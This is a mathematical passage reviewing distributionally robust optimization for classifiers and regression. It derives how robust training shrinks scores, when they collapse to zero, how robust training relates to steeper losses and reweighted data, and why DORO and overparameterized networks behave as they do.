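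For the KL divergence, Hu and colleagues close the gap in a remark. The KL weights are exponential in the loss, so they are never zero. If the loss is bounded, every input that occurs under $p$ therefore also occurs under $q^*$, and every robust solution agrees with the Bayes classifier almost surely under $p$. *RAD-TFM* (2026) proves for finite sets of examples that the weights are positive and the temperature $\gamma$ is unique. It also shows that as $\gamma$ falls to zero, the divergence approaches $-\log P(\mathcal{A})$, where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of examples with the highest loss. An example can therefore lose all its weight only when the radius reaches that value.

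### How far the scores shrink

The theorem does not give the size of the robust scores, but they can be calculated exactly for the KL ball and the logistic loss. The formulas from here on are derived from the definitions, not taken from Hu and colleagues.

Take an input with ordinary log-odds $L = \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ and robust score $s$. The logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$ for the label $+1$ and $\log(1+e^{s})$ for the label $-1$, and the first minus the second is exactly $-s$. Since the weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$, the adversary multiplies the odds of $+1$ by $e^{-s/\gamma}$, so the log-odds under $q^*$ are $L - s/\gamma$. The best score on any distribution is its log-odds, and the robust score is the best score on $q^*$. So $s = L - s/\gamma$, which gives

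$$s = \frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,L.$$

The adversary has one budget for the whole distribution, so $\gamma$ is the same at every input. Robust training multiplies every score by the same factor between 0 and 1. The scores keep their signs and order, so the decisions and the ranking of patients by risk stay the same.

We can check the formula for the best score using the dual form of the problem. According to *Decision Making under the Exponential Family* (2024), the worst-case loss over a KL ball of radius $\delta$ is the smallest value of $\gamma\delta + \gamma\log\mathbb{E}_p[\exp(\ell/\gamma)]$ over $\gamma \ge 0$. For a given $\gamma$, the learner therefore minimises $\mathbb{E}_p[\exp(\ell/\gamma)]$. At $\gamma = 1$ this is the average of $1 + e^{-ys}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. Bartlett and colleagues calculated that the best score for the exponential loss is half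 the log-odds, which agrees with the formula.

Other values of $\gamma$ also correspond to known losses. The α-loss family includes the logistic loss at $\alpha = 1$, and *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) derives its best score, $\alpha$ times the log-odds. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) gives the derivative of the α-loss, which matches that of $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$ up to a constant factor when $\alpha = \gamma/(1+\gamma)$. *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification* (2019) proves that the α-loss is calibrated for every $\alpha$ and convex for $\alpha \le 1$, the range that matters here.

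In the clinic example, $\gamma = 1$ corresponds to a radius of about 0.07. The predicted probability of flu falls from 70% to 60% for feverish patients and rises from 10% to 25% for the others. A clinic that treats anyone whose predicted probability is above 50% would treat the same people as before. A clinic with a cutoff of 20% would go from treating 30% of its patients to treating all of them, unless it also adjusted the cutoff.

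For other divergences the factor varies from input to input. If the adversary gives weight $h(\ell)$ to an example with loss $\ell$, where $h$ is increasing, the same reasoning gives

$$L = s + \log\frac{h(\phi(-s))}{h(\phi(s))}.$$

The right side increases with $s$ and has the same sign as $s$. So the robust score has the same sign as the log-odds, is never further from zero than the log-odds, and ranks inputs in the same order.

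With the hinge loss, the ordinary score is $+1$ or $-1$ at every input, however uncertain the label is. With a KL ball, the robust score is $\frac{\gamma}{2}L$, capped at $\pm 1$. At $\gamma = 1$, a feverish patient gets 0.42 and any other patient gets $-1$. The decisions are again the same, but the robust score partly reflects how uncertain the label is.

### An example with 90% labels

Suppose the likelier label has probability 0.9 at every input. The ordinary score for that label is $\log 9 \approx 2.20$.

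| KL radius δ | γ | Robust score | Predicted probability | Worst-case loss, robust model | Worst-case loss, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.02 | 3 | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 0.09 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.009 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 0.69 | 1.19 |
| 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.20 |

A radius of about 0.09 halves the score. Robust training lowers the worst-case logistic loss, by a lot at the larger radii, but only by making the model less confident when it is wrong. It doesn't lower the worst-case error. At radius 0.09 both models make identical predictions, so both are wrong on 10% of the training distribution and on 25% of their worst-case distribution.

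### More than two labels

The same calculation works for the softmax cross-entropy, where the loss on label $y$ is $-\log \pi_y$ and $\pi_y$ is the model's probability for that label. The adversary multiplies the probability of each label by a factor proportional to $\pi_y^{-1/\gamma}$, and the best prediction on $q^*$ is the label distribution under $q^*$. So $\pi_y \propto p(y|x)\,\pi_y^{-1/\gamma}$, and solving for $\pi_y$ gives

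$$\pi_y \propto p(y|x)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}.$$

This is the ordinary predicted distribution at a higher softmax temperature, $T = 1 + 1/\gamma$. For example, at $\gamma = 1$ the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The labels stay in the same order, so the predicted label doesn't change.

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) derives the same form for a different problem, finding the distribution with the highest entropy in a KL ball around $p$. The solution is proportional to $p^{1/T}$ with $T \ge 1$. The two problems are closely related because an unrestricted model's lowest cross-entropy on a given distribution equals the average entropy of the labels given the input, so the adversary does best by making the labels as uncertain as the budget allows.

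With three or more labels, robust training preserves the ranking of the labels at each input but may change the ranking of inputs by confidence. For example, if one input has label probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and another has 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05, the ordinary model is more confident about the first. At $\gamma = 1$ the top probabilities become 0.41 and 0.43, so the robust model is more confident about the second. A system that passes its least confident cases to a human could therefore pass on different cases after robust training.

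### The collapse to a constant score

In the 90% example, the score reaches zero at a radius of 0.51. Every distribution with two labels has such a limiting radius, which can be written in closed form.

A model that gives every input a score of zero has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on every example, and therefore on every distribution. Suppose the ball contains a distribution $q$ under which both labels have probability 50% at every input. Then every model has an average loss of at least $\log 2$ on $q$, so no model has a lower worst-case loss than the zero score.

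It remains to find how large the ball must be to contain such a $q$. Its labels are fixed, but the adversary can still choose how often each input occurs. For an input distribution $q(x)$, the KL divergence is

$$D(q\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - \log\bigl(2\sqrt{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}\bigr)\right].$$

This is smallest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)\cdot 2\sqrt{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}$, which puts more weight on inputs whose labels are already uncertain. The smallest value is the limit:

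$$\delta_{\max} = -\log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[2\sqrt{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}\right].$$

When $\eta = 0.9$ everywhere, the limit is $-\log 0.6 \approx 0.51$, as in the table. The quantity inside the expectation is also the lowest average exponential loss at an input, as Bartlett and colleagues calculated. If the input determines the label everywhere, the expectation is zero and the limit is infinite.

The limit for the clinic is 0.36. Hu and colleagues used a KL radius of 0.5 in their experiments, and at that radius an unrestricted robust model would therefore give every patient a 50% chance of flu, with or without a fever. Several of their robustly trained models, which were linear, had an average loss of 0.69.

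The Pearson ball has a larger limit, $1/\mathbb{E}_p[4\eta(1-\eta)] - 1$, which is 0.98 for the clinic and 1.78 for the 90% example. Neither limit depends on the logistic loss, because with any convex margin-based loss, a zero score has loss $\phi(0)$ on every example, and no score has a lower average loss when the labels are 50–50.

### Ties

Theorem 2 puts no upper limit on the radius, but its conclusion fails once the radius reaches $\delta_{\max}$. The robust score is then zero wherever both labels occur, so the prediction depends on how the software classifies a score of zero. Under the convention of Bartlett and colleagues, a zero counts as $-1$, so the clinic would predict flu for nobody and misclassify 28% of its patients instead of 16%. Under the opposite convention, it would predict flu for everyone and misclassify 72%.

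The proof fails when a robust score is zero, because it needs the predicted label to have a strictly lower loss than the other one. At a score of zero both losses are 0.69, so the adversary gains nothing by moving weight between the labels, and the proof doesn't reach a contradiction. The theorem therefore needs the unstated assumption that the robust scores are never zero. Ties in the training distribution don't cause a problem, because if both labels have probability 50% at an input, either prediction is a Bayes prediction.

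A similar condition appears in research on adversarial perturbations, where an attacker makes small changes to each input. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) covers losses for which a zero score is optimal when the labels are 50–50, as it is for every convex loss. For these losses, minimising the surrogate under attack is guaranteed to minimise the error under attack if and only if the best classifier under attack is essentially unique.

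Near-ties just below the limit also matter in practice. In the 90% example at a radius of 0.5, the theorem holds, but the robust score is only 0.02, compared with an ordinary score of 2.20. An estimation error of 0.03 in the wrong direction would reverse the robust model's prediction but not the ordinary model's.

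## Limited models and steeper losses

A linear model's scores all depend on the same few coefficients, so fitting one example better can worsen the fit at another. An unrestricted model avoids this because it can set its score at each input separately. The third theorem of Hu and colleagues covers limited models such as linear ones, and its conclusion is weaker than that of the first two. Under this theorem, robust training with one loss gives the same solution as ordinary training with a different loss, which rises faster on the examples the model gets wrong.

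### What a steeper loss is

Hu and colleagues call a loss $\ell_{\text{steep}}$ steeper than $\ell$ if its slope in the score $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial s} = h(\ell)\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s},$$

where $h$ is non-negative, non-decreasing and not constant. So the steeper loss multiplies the pull of each example by a factor that grows with the example's loss. For instance, let $m = ys$ be the margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. The logistic loss has slope $-1/(1+e^m)$ in $m$ and the exponential loss has slope $-e^{-m}$. The ratio is $1+e^{-m}$, which is $e^{\ell}$ for the logistic loss $\ell$, so the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss with $h(\ell) = e^\ell$.

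Theorem 3 applies to any model with a single real-valued score that is (sub)differentiable in its parameters, including linear models and neural networks. If $\theta^*$ is a stationary point of robust training on a sample, then for some steeper loss it is also a stationary point of ordinary training on the same sample. For a convex loss and a linear model, both problems are convex, so $\theta^*$ is a global optimum of each.

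Lemma 1 also shows that if the original loss is convex, margin-based and calibrated, the steeper loss is too, provided that $h$ is positive at the loss of a zero score. The steeper loss is convex because its slope, the product of $h$ and the original slope, rises with the margin. Before the original loss reaches its minimum, its slope rises towards zero while $h$ shrinks, so the product rises. Past the minimum, if there is one, both factors grow. Calibration needs only a negative slope at zero, which a positive $h$ preserves.

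### Why the weights fit inside the loss

The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the gradient of the weighted loss with the adversary's weights held fixed (Danskin's theorem). At a stationary point,

$$\frac1N\sum_i r_i^*\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}(s_i,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta g_\theta(x_i) = 0.$$

Suppose example $j$ has a lower loss than example $k$ but a higher weight. Swapping the two weights changes neither their average nor the divergence, but it raises the weighted loss by $(r_j-r_k)(\ell_k-\ell_j)/N$, so the original weights were not the worst case. If two examples have equal losses, giving both the average of their weights keeps the weighted loss the same and can't increase the divergence. The weight is therefore a non-decreasing function of the loss, and this function can serve as $h$. Multiplying the slope of the original loss by $h$ gives the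 slope of the steeper loss, and the equation above becomes the stationarity condition for ordinary training on the steeper loss.

The step for equal losses has a gap. Averaging the weights of examples with equal losses preserves the worst-case loss, but it may not preserve the equation. In the earlier example with 90% labels, the robust score is zero at any KL radius above 0.51, so every example has a loss of 0.69. A weight of 0.56 on the likelier label and 5 on the other keeps the score at zero. No function of the loss can produce both weights, because the two labels have the same loss. A function $h$ that is zero up to 0.69 still satisfies the wording of Theorem 3, but the resulting loss has zero slope at a score of zero and isn't calibrated.

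Away from this collapse, the condition in Lemma 1 is mild, as Hu and colleagues say. With KL it always holds, because the weights are never zero. With the Pearson divergence or CVaR, examples with low losses can get zero weight. But if the model can give every input a score of zero, a global optimum with the logistic loss keeps the cutoff below 0.69 unless the scores collapse, as in the unrestricted case. This is not guaranteed for a neural network that stops at a poor stationary point.

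### The steeper loss for each divergence

For KL the weights are proportional to $\exp(\ell/\gamma)$. With the logistic loss this is $(1+e^{-m})^{1/\gamma}$, and integrating the new slope gives

$$\ell_{\text{steep}}(m) = \gamma\,(1+e^{-m})^{1/\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the steeper loss is $1+e^{-m}$, the exponential loss plus a constant. AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up many weak ones, minimises the exponential loss. At $\gamma = 1/2$ the steeper loss is $\frac12(1+e^{-m})^2$, which grows like the square of the exponential loss. As $\gamma$ grows, the loss approaches the logistic loss plus a constant.

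The dual form of the KL problem gives a stronger result than Theorem 3. In this form, the worst-case loss is a minimum over $\gamma$, so robust training minimises over $\theta$ and $\gamma$ together. If the optimal value $\gamma^*$ is positive, the global solutions of robust training are exactly the models with the lowest average of $\exp(\ell/\gamma^*)$. This holds for neural networks and for any number of labels.

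Duchi and Namkoong's dual form gives the same result for the Pearson divergence, where the worst-case loss is

$$\min_\eta\ \sqrt{1+\delta}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[(\ell-\eta)_+^2]}+\eta,$$

and $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. Robust training then amounts to ordinary training with the loss $(\ell-\eta^*)_+^2$. For CVaR the loss is $(\ell-\eta^*)_+$.

However, $\gamma^*$ and $\eta^*$ are unknown until the robust problem is solved, because they depend on the data, the model class and the radius. So the same radius corresponds to a different steeper loss on a different dataset.

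### Two calibrated losses, two boundaries

Theorem 3 equates robust training with ordinary training on a different loss from the one the user started with. In an unrestricted model the difference doesn't matter, because all calibrated losses lead to the Bayes classifier, but in a limited model they can lead to different classifiers.

Suppose the clinic starts recording temperatures. Of its 100 past patients, 70 had a temperature of 37.0 °C, and 7 of them had flu. The other 30 had 38.5 °C, and 21 of them had flu. The clinic then adds a patient without flu, whose temperature someone mistypes as 43.0 °C. The model is a linear score $s = a + bx$, where $x$ is the number of degrees above 37 divided by 1.5, so the three readings are $x = 0$, 1 and 4.

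Without the last record, the model has two coefficients for two readings and can fit any pair of scores, so both methods predict flu at 38.5 °C and not at 37.0 °C. With that record, the model can no longer fit every combination of scores. The table compares ordinary training on the logistic loss with robust training on the same loss, using a KL ball of radius 0.047, for which $\gamma^* = 1$.

| | Ordinary training | Robust training |
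|---|---|---|
| Score at 37.0 °C | −1.79 | −0.78 |
| Score at 38.5 °C | 0.27 | −0.20 |
| Score at 43.0 °C | 6.45 | 1.52 |
| Predicts flu above | 38.3 °C | 39.0 °C |
| Errors on the 101 records | 17 | 29 |
| Worst-case logistic loss | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Worst-case error | 29% | 43% |

The robust model is exactly the one that minimises the average exponential loss. It predicts flu only for the record with the typo, so it misses every flu patient with a real fever. Robust training lowers the worst-case logistic loss from 0.78 to 0.64, as intended, but the worst-case error over the same ball rises from 29% to 43%. It must rise because, by the first theorem, it increases with the ordinary error. The radius is about a tenth of the 0.5 that Hu and colleagues used.

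The two boundaries do agree when the model is well-specified for the logistic loss. If the true log-odds are linear in the inputs, a linear model can represent them and any multiple of them. With a KL ball, the robust score is a fixed fraction of the log-odds, so given enough data both methods find the same boundary. With other divergences, that fraction varies with the log-odds, so the robust scores may not be linear.

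When the boundaries differ, the theory doesn't determine which has the lower error. In a limited class, neither the logistic loss nor its steeper version directly minimises the error rate.

### Outliers and wrong labels

The extra slope goes to the examples with the highest losses, which tend to include mislabelled ones. Suppose an example has a margin of −4 because its label is wrong. Under the logistic loss its slope is 0.98, about 8 times that of a correctly classified example with a margin of 2. Under the exponential loss its slope is 54.6, about 400 times that of the correctly classified example. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1, which limits the effect of a single mislabelled example on the fit, whereas the slopes of the steeper losses that KL produces are unbounded.

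Hu and colleagues suggested this as the reason their robustly trained models had higher error rates than ordinary ones, but they didn't test it. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested it in *DORO*. They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, with 5,049 training examples. Robust training with CVaR or the chi-square divergence gave lower test accuracy than ordinary training, and the accuracy fluctuated between epochs. They then trained an ordinary model, removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, and repeated this with a fresh model until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining 4,049 examples, robust training was stable and accurate.

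This part of the experiment is hard to interpret, because removing a fifth of the data based on high loss also removes difficult examples with correct labels, which robust training is meant to protect. The next part is easier to interpret, because Zhai and colleagues randomly flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced dataset and so knew that the new labels were wrong. Ordinary training did slightly worse, while both robust methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

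They also noticed that the robust training and test losses fell steadily while accuracy jumped around, and concluded that optimisation wasn't the problem. Scores near zero may also have contributed. The losses they plot for COMPAS are around 0.7, close to the loss of a model that scores every example zero, and when scores are near zero, a small change in the parameters can flip many predictions.

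### Discarding the highest losses

Zhai and colleagues propose a method called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), which assumes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data consists of outliers. Of all the distributions that could remain after removing that fraction, it chooses the one with the lowest worst-case loss, which means discarding the examples with the highest losses. The algorithm sorts the losses in each batch, drops the top fraction $\epsilon$, computes the robust loss of the rest and takes a gradient step. An example's weight therefore rises with its loss up to a cutoff and is zero beyond it, so the method doesn't correspond to a steeper loss.

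With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and all 101 of the clinic's records in each batch, the algorithm drops one record per step. It first drops the record with the typo, which has the highest loss under both models in the table, and the model returns to predicting flu at 38.5 °C.

Zhai and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA (detecting blond hair in photographs of faces) and CivilComments (detecting toxicity in online comments). They measured average accuracy and accuracy on the worst of several overlapping groups, defined for example by sex or race. The table gives both for CVaR, in percent, with the average first.

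| Dataset | Ordinary | CVaR | CVaR with DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 |

DORO improves on plain CVaR everywhere, and on CelebA even plain CVaR beats ordinary training by 12 points on the worst group. But these results depend on group labels, which the method is supposed to do without, because the researchers chose the stopping epoch, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ by worst-group accuracy on the validation data. They also tried to select models without group labels, for example by the lowest CVaR, but found no satisfactory strategy and left the problem open.

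Worst-group accuracy on CelebA also depended on $\epsilon$, peaking at $\epsilon = 0.005$ and then falling. The method can't distinguish a mislabelled photograph from a correctly labelled one of an unusual person, so it discards both when $\epsilon$ is large.

### Contaminated data since DORO

Zhai and colleagues prove that the model with the lowest DORO risk has a CVaR on the clean data close to the best achievable. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, restate the bound on the gap as $4\sigma_{2k}\,\epsilon^{1-1/(2k)}/\alpha$, where $\sigma_{2k}$ bounds the $2k$-th moment of the loss. With $k=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, values also used in the CelebA experiments, the bound is $4\sigma_2$. But any model whose loss has a root mean square of $\sigma_2$ has a CVaR of at most $\sigma_2/\sqrt{\alpha}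 \approx 3.2\sigma_2$, so the bound is uninformative at these settings. It becomes useful for smaller $\epsilon$ or if higher moments are bounded.

Li and colleagues criticise DORO mainly because this guarantee covers the exact minimiser and not the algorithm, which may not find it. Their counterexample is the simplest case, estimating a mean with $\alpha = 1$, where the algorithm just drops the points furthest from the current estimate. The clean points come from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, so nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt d$ from the true mean. The outliers all sit at one point, at the same distance. The average of all the data is therefore about $\epsilon\sqrt d$ from the true mean, in the direction of the outliers. If the algorithm starts there, the outliers are closer to the estimate than most clean points, so it drops clean points and keeps the outliers.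 With 10,000 dimensions and 1% outliers, the estimate stays off by at least about one standard deviation.

The example shows that a high loss is a reliable sign of an outlier only if the current model is already good. However, the example involves averaging points rather than classification, and trained networks may behave better. Li and colleagues also object that the guarantee limits the moments of the loss, whereas robust statistics usually limits those of the data, so the guarantee doesn't reduce to the classical results when there is no shift.

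Their own method separates the two problems. An adversary first corrupts a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training data, and the distribution then shifts from the clean one at test time. They give an efficient algorithm whose error grows like $\sqrt\epsilon$ and doesn't grow with the dimension. The algorithm works for Wasserstein balls and for convex losses with bounded slope in a linear score, such as the logistic and hinge losses. In that setting the robust problem is ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, so no example gets extra weight for having a high loss. They argue that f-divergence balls could be counterproductive with contaminated data because these balls amplify outliers. An efficient method with a comparable guarantee for f-divergence balls would have to overcome this amplification.

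### Regression

Theorem 3 also holds for regression, where the model predicts a number, but its consequences differ because a regression model is usually trained and judged on the same loss. A lower worst-case training loss is therefore a real gain.

For example, suppose that nine out of ten patients stay in hospital for 2 days and the tenth stays for 12, and the hospital wants a single forecast. Ordinary training on the squared error gives the mean, 3 days. Robust training with a Pearson ball of radius 0.5 allows the share of long stays to rise from 10% to as much as 31%, and gives 5.1 days. The robust forecast has a worst-case squared error of 21.5, against 26.0 for the ordinary forecast, but its squared error on the original patients is 13.5 instead of 9.0. It is the better forecast if long stays become sufficiently more common.

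The gain depends on the lopsided distribution of stays. In Duchi and Namkoong's example with symmetric noise, robust and ordinary regression can agree. The gain also depends on the data being correct. If the 12-day stays are typing errors, robust training has moved the forecast further towards those errors. Hu and colleagues warn users to check regression data for outliers before using an f-divergence ball.

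### Reweighted data instead of a steeper loss

The stationarity equation in the proof of Theorem 3 can also be read with the weights left on the examples instead of moved into the loss. A robust solution is then a stationary point of ordinary training with the original loss on reweighted data. In the clinic example, the typo counts 3.1 times, each flu patient at 37.0 °C counts 1.75 times, and each flu patient at 38.5 °C counts 1.23 times. The patients without flu at those two temperatures have weights of 0.81 and 1.00. Ordinary logistic regression on these data gives the robust model in the table. This reading also covers the collapse to a zero score, because two examples with the same loss can have different weights.

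Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove a general version for sets of distributions that need not be divergence balls. If the set is finite and the average loss on each distribution is differentiable, then every local minimum of the robust problem is a stationary point of the average loss on some mixture of the distributions. For an infinite set, they also require tightness, meaning that a single bounded region contains nearly all the probability of every distribution in the set. The gradient must be bounded and must not change too quickly with the parameters.

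In a KL or Pearson ball, the largest probability that any distribution can give to an event of probability $e$ is $W(e)$, the function that gave the worst-case error. $W(e)$ tends to zero with $e$, so these balls are tight. A mixture of distributions in the ball is also in the ball, so the reweighted data are one of the shifts the user wanted to guard against.

With a convex loss and a linear model, the stationary point is a global minimum on the reweighted data, but for neural networks it may not be a minimum. Słowik and Bottou give two loss functions, the larger of which is smallest at a point where their average has a local maximum, so ordinary training on the equal mixture would move away from the robust solution. They conjecture that such cases are rare in large networks, where the loss surface tends to be flat or curved upwards along the path of training.

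Conversely, a local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture is also a local minimum of a robust problem, but only if that problem subtracts a constant from the loss on each distribution, equal to the model's loss on that distribution. So a user can't choose the mixture weights first and expect plain robust training to produce the same model. As with the steeper loss, the right weights are known only after solving the robust problem.

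## Models that fit every training example

Reweighting the data changes the trained model only if the model has to accept errors on some examples to fit others. Many neural networks have more parameters than training examples and can fit every example. If such a model reaches zero loss on every training example, its weighted average loss $\frac1N\sum_i r_i\ell_i$ is zero whatever weights the adversary picks. Losses can't be negative, so no model does better, and this one solves both the ordinary and the robust problem. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this argument in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to explain why robust training often changes little in large networks.

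The argument holds for any divergence and any radius, as long as the adversary can only reweight the training examples. It does not cover Wasserstein balls, where the adversary can also put weight on other points.

Wen, Yu and Greiner (2014), in *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions*, had proved the more general result that if some model has the lowest loss under every reweighting, the ordinary solution does too. The ordinary solution's weighted loss minus that model's is linear in the weights, never negative, and zero when all weights are equal. If this difference were positive for some weights, a small step from equal weights in the opposite direction would make it negative, so it must be zero for all weights.

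The logistic loss never reaches zero, but it can get very close. If every training loss is below 0.001, the worst-case loss is below 0.001 for every ball, so robust training can reduce it by less than 0.001.

Sagawa and colleagues tested this with robust training over known groups, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. They trained two image classifiers and a language model until the models fitted nearly every training example. The table gives percentage accuracy on the worst group, with ordinary training first.

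| Dataset | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (land or water birds) | 100.0 / 100.0 | 60.0 / 76.9 |
| CelebA | 99.9 / 100.0 | 41.1 / 41.1 |
| MultiNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 99.9 / 99.0 | 65.7 / 66.4 |

Empirical risk minimization and the robust method both fit the training data perfectly and do badly on the worst test group. But on Waterbirds the robust model is 17 points better, so the zero-loss argument can't be the whole explanation. Many models fit the training data perfectly, and their predictions on new data can differ.

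### Which solution training reaches

Suppose a hospital forecasts how many days longer than average a patient will stay, from three yes-or-no features: fever, cough and age over 65. It has data on two past patients. One had a fever, was over 65 and stayed 3 days longer than average. The other had a cough, was over 65 and stayed the average time. A linear model with coefficients $(3-c, -c, c)$ fits both patients exactly for any $c$, because it has three coefficients and only two values to fit.

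Gradient descent on the squared loss converges to one of these perfect fits. Each step adds a multiple of each patient's features, $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, so coefficients that start at zero always have the form $(a, b, a+b)$. The only perfect fit of this form is $(2,-1,1)$. The weights on the patients change the size of the steps but not the form. With a learning rate of 0.5, the coefficients change as follows.

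| Steps | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.92, −0.92, 1.00) | (1.72, −0.49, 1.23) |
| 100 | (2.00, −1.00, 1.00) | (2.00, −1.00, 1.00) |

After 10 steps the two models would give different forecasts for a new patient, but after 100 steps they are the same model. Deleting the second patient, however, changes the result to $(1.5, 0, 1.5)$, because the steps can then use only the first patient's features. *Contextures* (2025) also notes that deleting examples changes the end point.

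### Generalized reweighting

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) turned this reasoning into theorems about a large class of algorithms, called generalized reweighting algorithms. At each step, these algorithms give every training example a weight and take a gradient step on the weighted loss. Ordinary training keeps the weights equal. Importance weighting fixes them in advance, for example so that each group counts equally. Robust training recomputes them from the current losses.

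For a linear model with the squared loss, their Theorem 1 shows that if the training inputs are linearly independent and the training loss goes to zero, the model converges to a solution that depends on the inputs, the labels and the starting point, but not on the example weights. This holds even if the weights change at every step. Theorem 2 guarantees that the loss goes to zero if the learning rate is small and each example's weight converges to a positive number.

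An f-divergence ball doesn't automatically meet that last condition. The adversary's weights depend only on the relative sizes of the losses, so they needn't even out as all the losses shrink. CVaR and large Pearson balls also give some examples zero weight, and those examples may change from step to step. Theorem 1 still applies if the training loss reaches zero.

Theorem 4 extends the result to fully connected networks. If all hidden layers have width $w$, the predictions of the reweighted and ordinary networks end up within a constant times $w^{-1/4}$ of each other. The proof approximates the network by a linear model around its initial weights. Zhai and colleagues start the output layer's weights at zero, so only this layer has a nonzero gradient at first. Their linear model therefore uses fixed random features, whereas practical networks learn their features. They acknowledge that results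 of this kind may not carry over to general networks.

The experiment used six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 coefficients. Ordinary training, importance weighting and robust training over groups all reached zero loss with the same coefficients. This result confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about large networks.

### Classification

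With the logistic loss, a model that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its scores. The coefficients therefore grow without bound during training, and the question is which decision boundary the model approaches.

Suppose the training set has one patient without flu at $x=-1$ and one with flu at $x=1$, the score is $s = ax+b$, and the flu patient has nine times the weight of the other. For a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is nearly $e^{-m}$. Since $9e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log 9)}$, the weight has the same effect as reducing the flu patient's margin by $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. Gradient descent on the exponential loss makes the flu patient's margin 2.2 larger than the other's, so $b$ approaches 1.1 and the boundary lies at $-1.1/a$. As $a$ grows, the boundary moves to zero, halfway between the patients, where equal weights would put it. This is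 the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest training example. But $a$ grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. With a learning rate of 1, $a$ is about 13 after a million steps, and the boundary is still at −0.08.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that linear models trained with any fixed positive example weights converge to the maximum-margin boundary, and that the distance to it shrinks as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps. Zhai and colleagues extended the result to example weights that change during training but converge to positive values. When they trained on the six digits for 10 million epochs, the directions of the weighted and unweighted models stayed about 0.06 apart. The loss had become so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and training stopped.

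They have no such theorem for wide networks without regularisation, because the linear approximation fails when the parameters grow without limit. The evidence there is experimental. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a large effect early in training, but for most ratios it had vanished after 1,000 epochs. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in random seed. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some randomness.

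### How this differs from the population theorems

The agreement comes from the model's capacity and from gradient descent. Unlike the theorems of Hu and colleagues, this result doesn't depend on the 0-1 loss or the Bayes classifier. It also holds for regression, and even if the adversary can only change the shares of known groups.

In the earlier example, where the more likely label has probability 90%, robust training on the true distribution shrank the scores but kept the Bayes decisions. A network that can fit each record separately instead gives every training record a large score for its recorded label, including the 10% with the less likely label. Robust training and empirical risk minimization can therefore produce the same classifier that has memorised noise.

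### Regularisation and early stopping

A penalty on the size of the coefficients stops the model from fitting the data perfectly, so the weights affect the result. In the hospital example, with a penalty of $\frac{0.01}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, the optimal fever coefficient is 1.97 with equal weights and 1.95 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With a penalty 100 times as large, the coefficients are 0.80 and 0.99, a wider gap, but the forecasts are worse. The first patient stayed 3 days longer than average, and the model now predicts 1.4 days longer with equal weights and 1.9 with unequal weights.

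Zhai and colleagues prove that this trade-off is general for wide networks. If the penalised network still gets its training loss below $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of ordinary unpenalised training by at most a constant times $\sqrt\epsilon$, plus a term that vanishes as the width grows. On the six digits, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 changed nothing, while one of 10 separated the three methods and kept the training loss above zero. For the logistic loss, they show only that the penalised network agrees with a maximum-margin model wherever that model's score exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks like $1/\sqrt{-\log 2\epsilon}$, so reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to $10^{-6}$ lowers it by less than half.

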